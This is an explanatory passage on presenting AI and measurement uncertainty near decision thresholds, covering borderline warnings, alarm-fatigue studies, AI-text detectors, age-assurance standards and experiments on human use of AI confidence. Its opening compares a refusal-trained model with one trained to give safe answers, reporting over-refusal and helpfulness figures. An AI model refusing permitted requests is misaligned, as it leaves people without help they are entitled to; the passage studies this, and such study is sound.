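Human reviewers compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

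The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than safety training. Even in that comparison, OpenAI chose the prompts, and its own models produced most of the ratings. The model trained with the new method was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. The helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so the two models' averages come from different sets of responses. The results are for 2025 models and do not show how well the method works in current ones.

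Developers can also improve refusals without moving the boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Developers can instead send uncertain requests to a second model. This works like the buffer zones described earlier, but helps little if both models make the same mistakes.

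## When to warn and what to say

A *borderline warning* tells the reader that a plausible input error could change the category. Unlike a buffer zone, it leaves the category in place and lets the reader decide whether to check. Deciding which results carry a warning requires another threshold.

### A threshold for warnings

The system estimates the chance that correcting plausible input errors would change a case's category, and warns if that chance exceeds a chosen level, *w*. When little is known about the case beforehand, the bell-curve formula from earlier gives a chance of about Φ(−margin / σ), so *w* determines how close to the threshold a case must be to get a warning. With *w* at 10%, the system warns about every case within 1.28σ of the threshold, and with *w* at 5%, every case within 1.64σ.

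Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and attaches a warning to 600 of them. Staff then measure those 600 cases again with a much more accurate instrument, and 180 change category. The share of warnings followed by a change is 180/600, or 30%.

The other 420 cases keep their category, so a warning does not mean that the category is wrong. If the scores are right on average, no more than about half of the cases with warnings can change category, because a case exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of belonging on the other side and every other case has a smaller chance. If 400 of the 600 cases had changed, the organisation should have suspected a systematic error and corrected the scores.

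The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* uses the term "positive predictive value" for the share of people judged to be over an age limit who really are. The equivalent here is the share of warnings followed by a change. The document argues that companies should not state only their false positive rate. In the example, if about 38 of the cases without a warning would also have changed, 9,782 of the 10,000 categories were stable, and only 420 of those, or 4.3%, carried a warning. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 4.3% even though 70% of its warnings lead to no change.

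The table shows what happens to the same 10,000 decisions at other values of *w*, assuming bell-curve errors and an even spread of cases around the threshold.

| *w* | Warnings | Warned cases that would change | Share of warnings followed by a change | Changes without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 286 | 114 | 40% | 104 |
| 20% | 459 | 157 | 34% | 61 |
| 13.6% | 600 | 180 | 30% | 38 |
| 5% | 897 | 206 | 23% | 11 |
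| 1% | 1,269 | 216 | 17% | 2 |

If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 600 warnings takes 100 hours. Lowering *w* from 13.6% to 1% raises this to about 211 hours and finds 36 more changes. The last step, from 5% to 1%, adds 372 warnings and finds about ten of those changes.

The best *w* depends on what a check costs and what a correction saves. If a check costs £3 and correcting a wrong category always saves £30, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a change is above 10%, so *w* should be 10%. This rule suits a shop that pays the same fine for every under-age sale, but not the invented clinic, where a flip near the threshold does little harm. With a σ of one percentage point, a patient scored at exactly 20% has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side, by an average of 0.8 points. At £10 a point, a perfect correction would save the clinic £4 on average. Even though this patient's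 category is as fragile as possible, the clinic should not ask for repeat measurements if they cost more than £4.

An organisation can test its warnings by remeasuring a sample of cases. If 180 of 600 warned cases change category, the 95% interval for the share that change runs from about 26% to 34%. The sample should include cases just outside the warning range, because a random sample of 500 unwarned cases would probably contain only about two changes. The second measurement also has to be less noisy than the first. If it is equally noisy, a case one σ from the threshold will change category 24% of the time instead of 16%, because both measurements contain errors.

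### What people do when most alarms are false

Hospitals have long experience with warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent ones, and about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

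Doctors also dismiss most computer warnings about prescriptions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed published studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. A high override rate can be appropriate, since a doctor may have a good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact. Likewise, if staff check all 600 borderline cases in the example, they will rightly keep the original category in 420. An organisation should therefore record whether somebody checked each case, as well as whether the category changed.

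Repetition seems to make the problem worse. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, so part of the effect may come from complicated visits, which produce more reminders and leave less time to deal with them.

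A laboratory experiment isolates the effect of false alarms more clearly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were real. Most of the rest responded to all of them or to none.

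Matching the share of warnings checked to the chance of a change is a poor strategy for borderline warnings. A reader who checks 30% of the 600 warnings, without knowing which are the most serious, makes 180 checks and finds about 54 of the 180 changes. She should check all 600 if a 30% chance of a change justifies a check, and none otherwise.

Some of these findings apply to AI outputs better than others. A monitor alarm interrupts a nurse with a sound, while a borderline warning usually appears beside a result that somebody is already reading, so it is less disruptive. An alarm for a heart rhythm that never occurred is a mistake, but a warning of a 30% chance of a change can be correct even if nothing changes. A reader who has checked ten such results in a row and found nothing may not care about this difference. The students' behaviour probably applies best to repetitive work, such as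 moderating posts, where people see hundreds of warnings and learn how often they matter. It is less relevant to a patient who sees one warning in her life.

### Alarms that come in grades

Making some warnings stronger than others can help keep people's attention. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Volunteers kept a moving target aligned while deciding whether four displayed numbers indicated a signal. A simulated monitoring system conveyed how likely a signal was through either colours or spoken phrases. These graded alarms could improve how the volunteers divided their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

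Of the 600 cases with warnings in the example, the 286 nearest the threshold each have a 40% chance of changing category, and the other 314 each have a 21% chance. If staff have time for only 286 checks, choosing cases at random would find about 86 changes, while checking those with the stronger warnings, nearest the threshold, would find about 114. That gain of a third depends on the estimates ranking the cases correctly.

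Field evidence on grading warnings comes from drug alerts. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts into three levels of severity, and the other showed them all alike. Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% at the first and 34% at the second, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so that figure doesn't show that the alerts persuaded anyone. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways. The grades described how bad an interaction would be, while a borderline warning describes how likely a change is. A system that reports only likelihood could give its strongest warning to a trivial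 case, so a grade should reflect both severity and likelihood.

*ClinGuard* proposes adjusting alerts according to how clinicians respond to them. When clinicians override more than a set share of alerts, the hospital tries a different threshold in shadow mode and adopts it only after clinicians have reviewed the results. The hospital also tracks near misses, since fewer alerts could let more dangerous errors through. The proposal has no outcome data. In the example, an override limit below 70% would be too low for borderline warnings, because even perfectly conscientious staff would exceed it.

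### What a useful warning contains

A reader who sees "this result may be unreliable" learns nothing that would help her decide what to do. She needs five pieces of information:

- the category
- the margin, compared with the usual error
- the input whose error is most likely to change the category
- a way to check that input
- what would happen differently if the category changed

The third item is easy to get wrong. It depends on how much an input's likely error moves the score, but many systems explain a result by listing the inputs that contributed most to the score. In a model of heart disease risk, the top input is often the patient's age, which the clinic usually knows exactly and so has little reason to check.

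In the invented heart disease model from earlier, the usual errors in blood pressure and cholesterol move the score by 0.7 and 0.6 points, and the combined σ is about 0.92 points. Suppose the clinic recommends a cholesterol-lowering drug at a risk of 10% or more, and a patient scores 10.6%. Her margin is 0.6 points, so there is about a 26% chance that accurate measurements would change her category. Blood pressure contributes slightly more error than cholesterol and is much quicker to check. Each unit of blood pressure adds 0.2 points, so a reading more than three units lower would change her category.

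A poor warning for this patient would be:

> High risk. Confidence: medium. This result may be inaccurate. Please use your clinical judgement.

A better one would be:

> High risk: 10.6% over ten years. The drug is recommended from 10%. Measurement errors usually move this estimate by about 0.9 points, and there is about a 1 in 4 chance that accurate measurements would put it below 10%. Check the blood pressure first. The recorded value is 144, and a value below 141 would change the category. Let the patient rest for five minutes, take two more readings and enter the average of all three. If the new estimate is below 10%, discuss diet and exercise and repeat the assessment in a year.

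The second message is longer, which is a reason to send it rarely. The clinic also has to test the claims in it. If "1 in 4" is accurate, about a quarter of the patients who get this message should change category after careful measurement. The advice to average all the readings prevents the doctor from repeating the measurement until she gets the answer she expects.

A system that can't estimate its usual error can still give the score and the threshold, but it should not invent an error figure. A reader who knows the instrument can then judge the margin for herself.

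### Why "51% confident" misleads

Some software reports the probability of the more likely outcome as its confidence. A figure near 50%, such as the 52% for the patient described earlier, marks a borderline case only if the threshold is also near 50%. The clinic refers patients at 20%, so warnings based on low confidence would go to patients near 50% instead of those near 20%. The table assumes a σ of two percentage points.

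| Probability of disease | Category | "Confidence" in the more likely outcome | Chance that a correction changes the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Refer | 51% ill | Practically none |
| 21% | Refer | 79% healthy | 31% |
| 19% | Send home | 81% healthy | 31% |

If the clinic warned whenever confidence was below 60%, it would flag the patient at 51%, whose category is the safest of the three, and miss the other two. The second row is also confusing, because a doctor would see a recommendation to refer beside 79% confidence that the patient is healthy. The recommendation and the confidence are both correct at this threshold, but the display gives no reason for the referral.

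A warning should state the probability, the threshold and the chance that the output would change category separately, and should avoid the word "confidence". For a patient with an estimated risk of 51%, the display could read "Refer. Estimated risk 51%, referral threshold 20%. Measurement errors are very unlikely to change this recommendation."

### How AI-text detectors present doubtful results

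Software that looks for AI-written text in student essays is a useful comparison, because its makers have tried several ways of presenting doubtful results. A wrong accusation can seriously harm a student, and a teacher usually has no independent way to test the text again.

In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that gave one of five verbal labels instead of a number. It announced the tool in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* and published how often each label appeared on its test texts. The last column adds a calculation for an invented school where AI wrote 10% of the essays.

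| Label | Human-written texts | AI-written texts | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Unclear | 50% | 34% | 7% |
| Possibly | 21% | 28% | 13% |
| Likely AI-generated | 9% | 26% | 24% |

At this school, students would have written three out of four essays labelled "likely AI-generated". If AI had written half the essays, the same label would be right 74% of the time. "Unlikely" and "unclear" mean practically the same thing at either school. Five labels are more informative than two only if they are well calibrated, and no fixed wording could be right for both schools. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

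Turnitin, whose software checks essays for plagiarism, also shows a percentage for AI writing and hides it when it is low. As Turnitin (2023) described the method at launch, the software splits an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, scores each sentence from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and combines the average scores into a figure for the whole document. The percentage is the amount of text the software identifies as likely AI-generated, according to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*. So "40%" means that the software flagged 40% of the text, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated.

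UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a guide for the university's teachers, says that a higher score means the submission is more likely to be AI-generated. This may be true as a rough tendency, but a teacher who reads it could easily mistake the percentage for a probability.

In May 2023, Turnitin began putting an asterisk beside scores below 20% because false positives were more common there, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Teachers could still see the number. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* says the asterisk was meant to reduce misinterpretation. According to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?*, a result from 1% to 19% now appears only as an asterisk with a percent sign, and the report highlights no text. Only reports from before 8 July 2024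 may still show a low score.

Hiding the number removes a figure that teachers could misuse, and it affects many essays. In the first six weeks, the software classified just over nine-tenths of 38.5 million submissions as less than 20% AI-written, which is below the present threshold for showing a number. This share includes submissions at zero.

But the design also creates a new threshold, with no warning above it. If the software flags 190 words of a 1,000-word essay, the teacher sees an asterisk. If it flags ten more words, she sees "20%" and highlighted passages, which looks like firm evidence. The asterisk causes a different problem for the student, because her teacher knows that the software found something, but neither of them can see which sentences it flagged and check them. An asterisk for 2% also looks the same as one for 19%.

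A better display for scores near 20% would show how much the score usually changes after small edits to the essay, and how often the software flags essays that students certainly wrote themselves. It would also list other evidence to consider, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student.

Age-estimation companies differ just as much in how they handle uncertain results. In Australia's trial, five of them could change the message to the user when an estimate was close to the threshold, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). When a result was uncertain, one company's system showed an advisory message or invited the user to try again, and others sent the result to a human reviewer. Few companies meaningfully explained to users or websites how to interpret a confidence score.

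### Does showing the margin invite manipulation and appeals?

A person who can see her margin can use it to cheat. Suppose a 16-year-old tries to enter an adults-only website and sees the estimate "17.2". She moves the lamp and gets 17.5, then puts on glasses and gets 17.9. She can see from each number whether the last change helped. If she saw only "no" each time, she would have to guess. Security specialists call this method iterative probing or hill climbing, and the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) lists it among the threats a company has to consider and declare.

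The objection is sound for this website, but whether it applies elsewhere depends on who reads the warning and what that person can change. A doctor who sees that a patient is 0.6 points above a threshold rarely has a reason to falsify the patient's blood pressure. Where applicants do have a motive, an organisation can show the margin to its own staff and give applicants less detail. The website could tell the visitor, "We could not confirm your age from this photograph. You can use an identity document instead." This lets her correct a mistake without giving her a number to aim at. But hiding the number does little good unless the website also limits how often she can try.

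Telling a loan applicant that her recorded income looks wrong is harmless if the bank verifies the correction against her payslips. If the bank accepts whatever she types, it has told her which figure to falsify. Organisations should tell people which input to check when they can verify the corrected value.

Privacy is another reason for restraint. The trial report's summary of the draft standard recommends answers such as "likely over 13" rather than a precise age. A verification company can follow this advice by sending the website a third answer, "too close to tell", without the estimate. The website then knows to ask for other evidence, but learns only roughly how old the visitor looks.

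One worry about appeals is their number. Suppose half of the 600 warned cases are refusals. If all 300 people appeal, 90 of them win, assuming the changes are split evenly between refusals and acceptances. At ten minutes a case, this takes 50 hours, which many organisations could manage. The greater problem is that nobody appeals against an acceptance. The 90 people who should have been refused stay accepted, so appeals correct errors in one direction only and have an effect like that of lowering the threshold. If people can appeal repeatedly, each new measurement also gives them another chance of an error in their favour.

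An organisation can avoid both effects by checking every warned case once, whichever side of the threshold it is on, and averaging the new measurement with the old one. It can then limit appeals by reopening a case only for new evidence, such as a birth certificate. Hiding the margin would also reduce appeals, but it would mainly stop people who don't suspect an error, and they have no other way to find out that their case was close.

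### What ISO/IEC 27566-1 and the EU AI Act require

The international standard for age checks is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (December 2025), usually known by its number, 27566-1. It is free, which is unusual for such standards. The International Telecommunication Union approved the same text on 9 April 2026 as Recommendation X.1901, which is in force.

The standard defines a degree of certainty as how confident one can be that a fact is true. But a website may request an actual age, a statement that someone is over or under an age, an age range, or a culture-specific indicator such as a year of birth, and none of these results has to include a margin of error to fit its definition. The standard also lets governments, regulators and businesses choose the method and the age limits. According to *Decoding ISO 27566-1 age assurance systems*, a summary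 by Paravision, which sells age estimation, the standard sets no minimum accuracy.

Australia's trial report makes the standard seem stricter. It cites the final draft as saying that systems should express the uncertainty of each estimate, for example through an error margin, and adapt their outputs accordingly. But the report came out in August 2025, four months before the standard, and its references do not match the published edition. It attributes one such passage to clause 6.4, which now deals with the use of resources, and cites a clause 11.2, although the published standard ends at clause 10. The standard's aims were also reworded. A draft quoted in Biometric Update's *New age assurance standard the culmination of enormous amount of work* referred to "indicators of confidence", while the final text has "indicators of effectiveness", which measure how well a system achieves a characteristic.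 The trial report is therefore not reliable proof that the published standard requires an error margin with each result. A further part of the standard, on how to analyse and compare systems, is still listed as a draft.

Companies that want a certificate under the Age Check Certification Scheme's own rules must publish a statement of how effective their system is, claim one of four accuracy levels (80%, 90%, 95% or 99%) and show that people can complain and obtain redress. The accuracy levels are averages, so they are a poor guide to performance in borderline cases. Suppose 90% of the test subjects are far from the age limit and the software misjudges 1% of them, while the other 10% are within a year of the limit and it misjudges 40% of those. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, which is enough for the 95% level.

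The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in education, policing and medicine. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that can affect that accuracy, and any information needed to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the system's overseers interpret its output correctly, avoid over-relying on it and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. None of these articles expressly requires a margin or a probability of error with each result, but a provider could hardly explain a borderline output properly without one.

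The main duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as marking exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

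## How people use reported confidence in borderline cases

*Reported confidence* is a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, given as a number or phrase such as "80% sure" or "probably, but please check". Designers display it to help people decide when to follow or overrule the system. It should be most useful near a threshold, where the category is least reliable, but few experiments examine those cases separately.

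### Three outcomes that can move apart

A display can change how often people follow an AI, how much more often they follow it when it is right than when it is wrong, and how many of their final decisions are right. Researchers often treat an increase in one as an increase in all three. The table gives invented results for 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of which the AI answers correctly.

| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final decisions right |
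|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 58 |
| A | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 66 |
| B | 56 of 70 (80%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 74 |
| C | 42 of 70 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 57 |

With display A, people follow the AI more but are no better at telling when it is right. Their decisions still improve because the AI is right more often than not. With display B, they follow it slightly less overall but are much better at choosing when to follow it. With display C, people are more selective than with no display, but their decisions get slightly worse because they reject too many right answers.

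*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes a real case that resembles display A. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Extra information about the AI made people accept its answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Decisions still improved, because the AI was so much more accurate than people that almost any increase in reliance on it helped.

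### Guessing who earns more than $50,000

Zhang and colleagues wanted a fairer test, so they chose a task in which people and the AI were closer in ability. They asked 72 online workers to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, participants made a prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. On average, participants' own predictions were right 65% of the time and the AI's 75%.

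The experiment used the same number of cases from each of five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. The AI predicted the more likely outcome, so its threshold was 50%, and the lowest band contained the cases closest to the threshold.

When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who could see this figure switched to the AI's answer more often than people who could not. Between 50% and 80% there was little difference, although people who saw a figure below 60% seemed to trust the AI slightly less. The display therefore made people follow the AI more when it was most reliable, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

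This is probably because there was little to gain at either end of the confidence range. People already agreed with the AI in most high-confidence cases. When its confidence was low, they had good reason to doubt it, but their own answers were no better.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect near the threshold. The 36 people who saw the confidence figures each made eight decisions in the lowest band, for a total of 288. Even if these decisions were independent, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

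### Why borderline cases are hard for people too

A case often lies near a threshold because the evidence is mixed. One profile from the experiment describes a married 50-year-old manager. About half of the people in his occupation earned more than $50,000, but only about two in ten people with his level of education did. A person who looks at these facts has the same conflicting evidence as the software.

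The table shows why this matters. It assumes yes-or-no questions and independent errors.

| AI is right | Person is right | They disagree | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 28% | 86% |
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 70% | 48% | 34% |

In the second row, the final decision is right 55% of the time whether the person follows the AI always, never or at random, so even a perfectly understood warning cannot improve accuracy. In the third row, the person knows something that the AI does not. Someone who follows the AI in half of the disagreements is right 62.5% of the time, while someone who learns to ignore it in these cases is right 70% of the time.

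A warning about input errors can prompt people to gather new evidence. For example, a doctor who takes another blood pressure reading gets information that neither she nor the software had before. Experiments in which people can only look at the same data again may therefore underestimate how useful a borderline warning can be.

Confidence scores matter most when the person and the AI disagree, which is also when they are least trustworthy. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Teams answered first, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.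 Across the tournaments, when humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance.

Poor calibration contributed to this result, but even a well-calibrated AI has the problem to some degree. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence, and an expert is right in 80% of those cases. If their errors are independent on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right only 69% of the time when they disagree. The 90% is an average over all those cases, and the expert's disagreement is evidence that the AI has made a mistake. Everyone in the tournaments saw the confidence scores, so the results do not show whether displaying them helped.

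### An AI described as 76% accurate

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first of three experiments, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles with one panel missing. They answered once alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the AI. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

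| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy but not confidence. The explanation raised only confidence, so a hospital that judged explanations by how confident its doctors felt would wrongly conclude that they improved accuracy.

Copying the AI every time would hardly have helped the students when their first answer differed from the AI's. A supplementary analysis covers 206 such puzzles, and its percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of them, or 52%. After seeing the AI's answer, the students were right on about 50%. The 49.8% figure therefore doesn't show that they wasted good advice, even though they had read that the AI was about 76% accurate. That 76% was a rough average for two different models. One had scored 87.9% on a standard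 test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, had solved 10 of 16 puzzles.

The results also provide little evidence about borderline cases. Cohen and colleagues average over all the puzzles, and the students saw only a general accuracy figure, which was the same for easy and hard puzzles.

### Percentages, explanations and other formats

In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students harder visual puzzles, with 20 students in each of five groups. One group worked without the AI and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four each saw the AI's answer in a different format: by itself, with a written explanation, with a heatmap, or with the AI's probability for every option. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

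The third experiment used logic questions from a law school admission test, with four groups of 20 students. The AI was ChatGPT-5, and the questions were chosen so that it was right on six out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
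| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations improved all three outcomes, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone. Explanations may have helped here and not with visual puzzles because a reader can check each step of the reasoning in a logic question. The result needs confirmation, since the groups were small and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, which looks like a copying mistake.

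The probabilities worked poorly on the logic questions partly because they were inaccurate. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so students could not use them to tell which questions needed more thought. Accurate percentages might have worked better, so the result doesn't show that people cannot use percentages.

The second experiment provides limited evidence about borderline cases. Cohen and colleagues afterwards applied a rule to the answers of students who had seen the AI's probabilities. The rule used the AI's answer when its most probable option led the runner-up by more than a set amount, and otherwise kept the student's. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, so the students had used the probabilities less well than a simple rule based on the margin. Nobody tested the rule on new people, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

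None of the three experiments tested ranges or prediction sets, though in principle both could suit borderline cases. A display of "17% to 25%, referral threshold 20%" shows a doctor that the category is uncertain. A prediction set that contains both "ill" and "healthy" makes no recommendation, so the doctor has to decide on her own. That helps if she is right 70% of the time and the AI 55%, but not if both are right 55% of the time.

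### Do people reject confident accusations?

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people deviated more from an AI's verdict when the AI reported higher confidence. The 373 participants read ten short accounts of events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true. A slider showed the verdict of a fictitious lie detector at one of five levels, from "indecisive" to "very confident", and participants then set their own slider. The detector was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other.

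On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), participants' ratings averaged 19 points higher than the detector's for statements it had classified as lies and 5 points lower for statements it had classified as true. The gap grew with the detector's confidence, especially for statements classified as lies.

Part of this pattern could arise even if people ignored the detector. Suppose a participant rates every statement 60 because she thinks most people are honest. Her rating is 15 points from a low-confidence accusation at 45, but 55 points from a high-confidence one at 5. She would seem to resist confident accusations more strongly, although she treats every verdict the same way. The measure also counts a participant's rating of 30 as a large deviation from a detector score of 5, even though both mean "lie".

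Participants gave the detector some weight, since those with the better one judged more accurately. Their ratings were higher for the true statement in about 76% of pairs containing one true and one false statement, compared with 57% for people with the weaker detector. But the better detector alone scored 90%, so human involvement made its results worse.

Loconte and colleagues analyse the "indecisive" verdicts separately, but they assigned the confidence levels at random, so the better detector was right about 89% of the time even when it was "indecisive". Someone who sensibly treated those verdicts as uncertain would have lost accuracy. The experiment can show how people react to displayed low confidence, but not whether that reaction helps when the low confidence is justified.

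### Hedged wording

A system can also express doubt in words. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI replies about factual claims and matters of opinion. The replies varied in how much detail they gave and in whether they sounded unsure, moderately confident or very confident. Detailed replies with moderate confidence changed people's beliefs most. Very confident replies also shifted beliefs but were less likely to reverse them.

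In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, people were more likely to move away from the AI's position when its answer sounded uncertain, often because they had misunderstood which side the answer supported. A warning should therefore state the category clearly before it expresses any doubt. The experiment measured how far beliefs moved but not whether they became more accurate, so it cannot show which wording leads to the best decisions.

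*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the closest test of a borderline warning. In its task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI (GPT-4.1) tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person normally cannot see which piece the AI has chosen. In the experiment, 210 people, divided into five groups, looked at recordings of this task and decided whether to accept the AI's moves. About 36% of those moves were right.

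The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and the 36% figure. A response counts as appropriate if the person accepts a right move or does not accept a wrong one.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| Message and description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
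| Description, with doubt expressed about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, with doubt expressed when the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves about equally often. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece let people compare it with the piece they wanted, which prevented many errors with almost no downside. A borderline warning can likewise give the recorded blood pressure, so that a doctor can notice if it looks wrong.

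The third row shows how much well-placed doubt could add. Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to choose which moves to hedge, so they never hedged a correct one. A real system does not have the answers, but it could express doubt whenever a measure of its own uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, which is what the fourth row tests.

That measure was almost useless for these moves. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so flagging moves at random would have done nearly as well. Even so, when the AI expressed doubt about a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When it expressed no doubt about a wrong move, acceptance was 62%, slightly higher than the 56% with the description alone, perhaps because people took the lack of doubt as reassurance.

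Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good. Their data are consistent with that but do not establish it, because acceptance did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the second and fourth rows. The results do show that hedges can make an AI seem much less confident without clearly helping people tell right moves from wrong ones.

Later papers differ in how they describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". Poelitz and colleagues say hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, while Wu and colleagues say it reduced overreliance on wrong answers. Less overreliance would normally improve accuracy unless people also rejected more right answers, so a summary that mentions only one of these outcomes is easy to misread.

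### Is calibrated confidence always the most useful?

A designer might consider showing inaccurate confidence numbers if people misuse accurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks, including identifying a city from a photograph and detecting sarcasm. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used as a stand-in for an AI. People answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then change their answer, which they did only about half the time.

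Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of this behaviour and used it to find a way of exaggerating the advice that should improve people's final answers. If *p* is the probability of the answer that the AI favours, they displayed

1 / (1 + e^−(*α* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*))

Setting *α* = 1 and *β* = 0 leaves *p* unchanged. A positive *β* sets a minimum confidence, even for the weakest advice. This minimum is 73% when *β* is 1.

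In the main experiment, exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further test with 100 people in Britain, which used the two tasks with the most accurate advice, it improved accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Taken together, the gains were statistically significant.

These gains resemble those of display A in the invented example. In the initial data, people were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing advice, while the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so pushing people towards it was likely to help even if they became no better at recognising its mistakes. In simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate and 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

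The method exaggerates small differences near a threshold. With *α* and *β* both at 1, it displays advice of 51% as 74% and advice of 49% as 26%. A tiny input error could then change the displayed probability by 48 points, and the user would have no sign that the case was close. The fitted curve had the same kind of jump at 50%.

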